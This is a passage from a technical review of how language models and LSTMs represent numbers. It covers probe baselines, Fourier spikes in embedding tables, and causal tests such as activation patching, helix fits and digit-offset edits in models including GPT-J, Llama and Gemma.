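Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, generalises this idea by placing each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that some simple input already allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is then

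$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

For remainders mod 4, a probe can score 33 from parity alone, and the maximum is 100 because the token determines the number. The Transformer's score is about 2% of the way from 33 to 100, GPT-2's is 47% and Llama-3.2-1B's is 94%.

When interpreting a probe score, the best achievable score can matter as much as the floor. Garg trained small Transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, then moved them to data where the noise came mainly from a different source. The probe's R² for a key statistic fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the new data also contained less information about the statistic, and the best achievable score fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The models recovered 78% of the available range before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score does not indicate a damaged representation.

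The Transformer trained on randomly drawn numbers and the LSTM both score near chance at T = 10. The Transformer could not have scored well with that training data, so its score is no evidence about what Transformers can represent. A higher score was possible for the LSTM, since a PPMI table built from the same text reaches a κ of 27.

### Whether a better probe could close the LSTM's gap

Fu and colleagues also applied two nonlinear probes to their models. One is a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The other is a recursive feature machine, which makes predictions based on how similar a new example is to the training examples, and repeatedly adjusts which directions count towards similarity. They show the results only as plots and draw no separate conclusion from them.

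Nonlinear probes are well suited to a case like T = 5, where the information is linearly available in ten classes and the probe only has to merge them. In the LSTM, those classes are not linearly available. The neural network probe has about 66,000 parameters for 900 training numbers, so it can memorise even more easily than the linear one. A second failure from such a probe would add little evidence that last digits are absent, because Zhu and colleagues' neural network probes also failed to improve on linear ones in the models they tested.

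The LSTM's Fisher ratio gives a rough limit on how well a linear probe can do. With Gaussian noise and equally spaced class means, the best accuracy is about 58%, or a κ of 53. That is far above the LSTM's measured κ of 2 but well below the Transformer's 85.

The sine-based probe would be the most informative to try next, because it has already recovered numbers in a case where a linear probe for remainders scored below chance. Nobody appears to have run it on an LSTM. If it recovered exact values, the LSTM's table would contain much more than token frequency, and Fu and colleagues' account of it would be wrong. Failure is more likely, because the LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw counts, and token frequencies can distinguish 437 from 438 without providing any rule that carries over to 439.

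Under the same test, a linear probe can decode last digits from the Transformer's embeddings but not from the LSTM's, so last digits are less accessible in the LSTM regardless of how stronger probes perform. Concluding that they are missing from the LSTM altogether would require the stronger probes to fail as well, at several penalty strengths and with shuffled labels for comparison. Comparing against shuffled labels would also help determine whether the LSTM's κ of 9 at T = 2 is real, provided the probe is refitted after every shuffle. In Braun's simulations, a test that kept the fitted probe fixed gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a test that refitted it.

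## Whether the model uses the periodic feature

Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the information. Three claims about a periodic feature need separate evidence: that it is visible in the Fourier spectrum, that a linear probe can decode it, and that the model's output depends on it. The LSTM's spikes support the first claim but not the second. The first two can also be true when the third is false. Suppose each embedding represents a number's last digit as a point on a circle and its size on a separate axis, and the next layer multiplies the circle's two coordinates by zero. The spectrum has a spike and the probe is always right, but the circle can't affect the model's output.

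### Removing a feature and replacing it

Testing the third claim takes an intervention. The researcher changes the feature inside the model, leaves everything else alone, and measures what happens to the output. In an embedding table, removing a period can be done exactly. For any T that divides N, the waves at the harmonics of period T add up to

$$N^{-1/2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} F_{\ell/T}\,\exp(2\pi i \ell n/T)=\delta_{n \bmod T},$$

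which is the offset of a class mean from the overall mean. Deleting the harmonics therefore means subtracting from each embedding the offset of its own class. This sets Φ_T to zero and leaves the within-class scatter S_W unchanged.

Deleting whole directions from the embedding space is cruder than subtracting the class offsets. In the interleaving construction, where e(n) = Ar + Bm, subtracting the offsets removes the last digit r and keeps the block number m. Deleting the single direction removes both, so any damage to the output could come from losing m.

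Replacing the feature is more informative than removing it, because removal can damage the output simply by giving the network vectors that never occurred in training. A researcher could take the embedding of 436, subtract the offset for numbers ending in 6 and add the offset for numbers ending in 8. If the model uses the offset as the last digit, it should then answer 436 + 1 with 439, a specific error that is unlikely to arise by accident.

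### Fourier filters on GPT-2 XL

The first removal experiments on a pretrained model removed frequencies from the scores for candidate answers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with operands up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly. Each attention layer, and each MLP layer (which processes every token's vector separately), adds a vector to a running total. The dot product of that vector with a number's embedding is the layer's contribution to that number's score as a candidate answer. Zhou and colleagues took the Fourier transform of these contributions across the candidates. To delete a set of frequencies, they replaced a layer's output with the nearest vector whose contributions had no power at those frequencies.

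They put the boundary between slow and fast waves at a period of about 10.4. Deleting the fast waves from the MLP layers or the slow waves from the attention layers made no difference to accuracy. Both kinds of wave were necessary somewhere in the network, so they concluded that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly work out its remainders.

Part of this result would hold for almost any model that gives exact answers. Suppose a model scores the right answer 1 and every other candidate 0, which makes a peak with equal power at all frequencies. Deleting the short-period waves turns the peak into a broad bump that is still highest at the right answer, but its lead over the neighbouring numbers shrinks from 1 to about 0.01. A little noise elsewhere would then cause errors, however the model had found the answer. The difference between attention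 and MLP layers is better evidence, because it locates the fine distinctions between candidates in one kind of layer. But the filter deletes all short periods together, so the result doesn't show that periods 2, 5 and 10 are the ones that matter, though the large components that Zhou and colleagues found at those periods make it likely.

They also trained a network of the same design on addition, starting from random weights. It was less accurate and showed no sign of Fourier features, but it reached perfect test accuracy when they gave it the pretrained embeddings. They copied the whole embedding table, including whatever it encodes about size and frequency, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the periodic part either.

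### Patching a fitted helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came closer to isolating the periodic feature's role because they compared periodic replacements with non-periodic ones. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, mainly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter Transformer. They modelled the vector for a number *a* as a linear function of nine quantities: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They called this representation a generalised helix because it combines circular terms with a linear one.

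Kantamneni and Tegmark used a test called activation patching. The model processes a + b, and the researcher stores the vector at the token a. The model then processes a different sum, a′ + b, with the stored vector replacing the one at a′. If the stored vector contains the information needed to compute a + b, the model's score for the original answer should rise. They measured this rise with the true vector and then with several fitted approximations of it, and repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer.

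| Task | True vector | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Ninth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

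The success of the circles alone doesn't show that the model depends on the last digit. The numbers from 0 to 99 go around the period-100 circle only once, so a position on it identifies the number without the shorter periods.

The ninth-degree polynomial is the more useful comparison because it can closely follow one slow turn of the helix, but not ten or fifty. The helix's advantage over the polynomial must therefore come mostly from periods 2, 5 and 10. That advantage is 4.12 in both addition and subtraction, about half of the true vector's effect. It is zero for division by 5, where a number's rough size nearly determines the answer. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the short periods when it adds and subtracts.

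The a mod 2 row calls for some caution about the measure. A ninth-degree polynomial can't alternate between odd and even numbers, yet it achieves 0.88 of a possible 0.98. This may be because the measure counts any rise in the right answer's score, even if the wrong answer's score rises just as much. Differences between fits on the same task should be less distorted, because a general rise would affect all the fits.

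Kantamneni and Tegmark also removed the helix's directions from GPT-J's vectors, which hurt performance about as much as removing the vectors entirely. This removal includes the straight line and the period-100 circle, so it gives less evidence about the short periods than the polynomial does. Their fits were also much more effective after the model's first layer than at the raw embeddings. The evidence that GPT-J uses periodic features for addition is therefore mainly about hidden states, and only indirectly about the spikes in embedding tables.

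Editing a single digit would be a more direct test. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) models numbers as digits arranged on circles, and Štefánik and colleagues credit it with showing that a probe can recover those digits accurately. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe its causal results as limited. A convincing digit edit would change the answer by exactly the amount of the edit and leave the other digits unchanged, as in the example with 436.

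### Making embeddings more sinusoidal

If a model relies on the periodic pattern, embeddings that fit the pattern badly should cause errors, and repairing them should reduce those errors. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this with the four numbers that their sine-based probe misread in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They froze the probe and adjusted the four embeddings until it decoded them correctly. The model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on sums with one of these numbers as an operand or as the answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications.

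The researchers call the scale of the experiment anecdotal, and four embeddings in one model can't support a general claim. Editing those embeddings also left about three-quarters of the addition errors on those numbers uncorrected. Across all the sums tested, only 4.6% of this model's errors involved an operand that the probe misread, so imprecise embeddings could explain only a small part of its mistakes. The edit also doesn't isolate the last digit, because the probe's sine waves include slow ones that encode a number's rough size. Applying equally large random changes to the same four embeddings would show how much of the improvement depends on the sinusoidal pattern.

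The same paper shows that accurate addition doesn't require sinusoidal embeddings. The number embeddings in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B bear little resemblance to a sinusoidal pattern, and the sine-based probe does poorly on them. Yet the model's error rate is 0.05% on addition and 0.37% on subtraction. Of the eight models that Kadlčík and colleagues tested, only Phi 4 made fewer addition errors. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which has the usual sinusoidal pattern, made nearly five times as many as OLMo.

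OLMo 2 32B could still use periodic features internally. GPT-J's helix became much more useful after one layer, and OLMo's early layers could similarly build sine waves from embeddings that lack them. Patching a helix into OLMo's hidden states would settle whether the model uses one. Until someone does that, OLMo is evidence that accurate addition doesn't require a sinusoidal embedding table, but we don't know whether it requires a sinusoidal computation.

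Štefánik and colleagues intervened on hidden states instead of embeddings. They trained sine-based probes to read the answer from each layer. For every number, they then constructed a vector that the probe would decode as that number. When a model was about to answer wrongly, they blended its hidden state with the vector for the right answer. At the best layer and blending strength, this corrected up to 30% of wrong multiplications and 42% of wrong divisions.

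The paper presents this as evidence that the precision of the sinusoidal pattern determines a model's accuracy, but the blended-in vector contained the correct answer. The corrections show that later layers can respond to an answer written in this form, but not that imprecise sine waves caused the original errors or that the model normally stores its answers this way. Blending in the vectors for wrong numbers would at least test whether the later layers follow the code. If they do, the model should output those numbers.

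### Decoding paired with intervention

Several studies from 2026 test both whether a feature is present in a network and whether the network uses it. The two results don't always agree.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, using features with periods 2, 5 and 10, and then maps 14 to February. It does this even though it arranges the months on a circle, where it could add by rotating with period 12. A spectrum of the month vectors would therefore have pointed to the wrong period. The finding also supports the view that the model uses periods 2, 5 and 10, since it relies on them even in a task whose natural period is 12.

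Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, compared decoding and removal in 12 small Transformers trained on addition modulo 47. He tested each network at one checkpoint where it had memorised its training sums and a later one where it also solved unseen sums. By the later checkpoint, a linear probe on the first attention layer was better at predicting the answers to held-out sums. The harm from removing the frequencies behind this encoding of the answer had also grown, by 2.79 bits per unseen sum and 1.09 bits per training sum. For comparison, a blind guess among 47 answers scores 5.55 bits worse than a certain correct answer. The networks therefore came to depend on these frequencies most for the sums they had not memorised.

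The probe and the removal test gave different results when Yang instead took the frequencies from matched networks that had trained on fewer sums and never generalised. Removing those frequencies from the successful networks still hurt performance on unseen sums more, but the improvement in the probe disappeared. The output can therefore depend on frequencies that give no probe gain. These are two-layer networks on a task that calls for modular arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to language models.

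*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found that intervening on Fourier features controlled the answer much more reliably in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts both text and images. The method learns a small set of directions in a model's hidden state such that swapping the coordinates along them between two runs should make one run produce the other's answer. Swapping only the 11 learned directions most aligned with the model's Fourier features reproduced about 84% of the full effect in Llama, but about 23% in Gemma. Editing the Fourier features directly produced the intended number 52% of the time in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is near chance, even though a circle of last digits is clearly visible in Gemma's late layers.

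Juan and colleagues conclude that Fourier geometry is "a signature, not a causal basis". This is partly right for Gemma. The other 11 directions reproduced only 7% of the effect on their own, so Gemma also needs the directions most aligned with the Fourier features, even though those aren't sufficient alone. These directions are only weakly aligned in Gemma, where their average squared cosine with the Fourier features is 2.6%, compared with 13.1% in Llama.

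Some of the difference may come from how the two models write numbers. Llama writes a two-digit answer as one token, so it has to produce the last digit immediately, while Gemma writes the tens digit first. Juan and colleagues edited Gemma just before it wrote the tens digit, when it did not yet have to produce the last one.

Another of their experiments shows that Gemma stores the second digit for later. They split the learned directions into 9 that align with the scores for the next digit and 13 hidden ones that have no direct effect on those scores. In a run set to answer 52, they replaced the coordinates along the 13 hidden directions with those from a run whose answer was 57. Across many such pairs, the first digit stayed the same, and the second changed to the substituted one in 77.6% of cases. This is close to the ideal digit edit, because it changes one digit and leaves the other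 alone. The result shows that the output depends on a stored digit, but the hidden coordinates could encode that digit in a form other than a circle.

Directions learned from sums in text or in images had on average 53.2% of the normal effect when reused for the same operation in the other format. A rotation and a change of scale raised this to 91.4%. The visible Fourier planes for text and images hardly overlap, so a plane found with text prompts would be a poor guide to which directions to edit for images.

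### Learning addition after pretraining

In Fu and colleagues' fine-tuning comparison, the Transformer pretrained on the original text learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the Unigram Replace model. Both models started with spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, so spikes alone aren't enough for fast learning.

The comparison can't show that separable classes help with addition, because the Unigram Replace model also missed everything else a model can learn about numbers from ordinary text. This probably affected more than its embedding table. In the randomised text, attending to an earlier number never helps prediction, so training did not favour attention between numbers, which addition requires.

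Two of Fu and colleagues' other models would allow a better comparison. The model trained on one number per segment has a κ of 45.0 for last digits, but it could not learn to relate two numbers to each other. The Swap Numbers model has a κ of only 28.8, but it was trained on natural sequences of numbers throughout training. The one-number model should learn addition faster if separable classes speed up learning, and more slowly if practice at relating numbers matters more.

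### An untested case: the LSTM

The third claim is hardest to predict from the other two for the LSTM, which has large spikes but a failed probe. Fu and colleagues don't report removing the periodic component from it. Removal would probably have some effect, even though the probe failed.

If the spikes come from token frequency, the model needs them to predict how often each number occurs. In the invented counts for the numbers 10 to 29, numbers ending in 0 make up 29% of occurrences. Suppose a model's embeddings encode the logarithms of these counts exactly, and a researcher subtracts the period-10 offsets. The model would then predict numbers ending in 0 only 10% of the time, and its loss on ordinary text would rise. By the usual standard of an ablation study, the model's output depends on the periodic component, even though the model has never computed a remainder.

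A removal test that measures only the loss would therefore give a misleading result for the LSTM. Exchanging offsets would be more informative. The researcher could give 436 the offset of numbers ending in 8 and let the model continue a list that counts up to 436. The edit would apply only where the model reads the number, not where it scores the next token. A model that uses the offset as a last digit should tend to continue with 439. If the offset encodes only frequency, the model might treat 436 as a slightly more or less common number, but it should have no particular tendency to produce 439. The test requires an LSTM that can continue such a list, and Fu and colleagues' model may not be able to.
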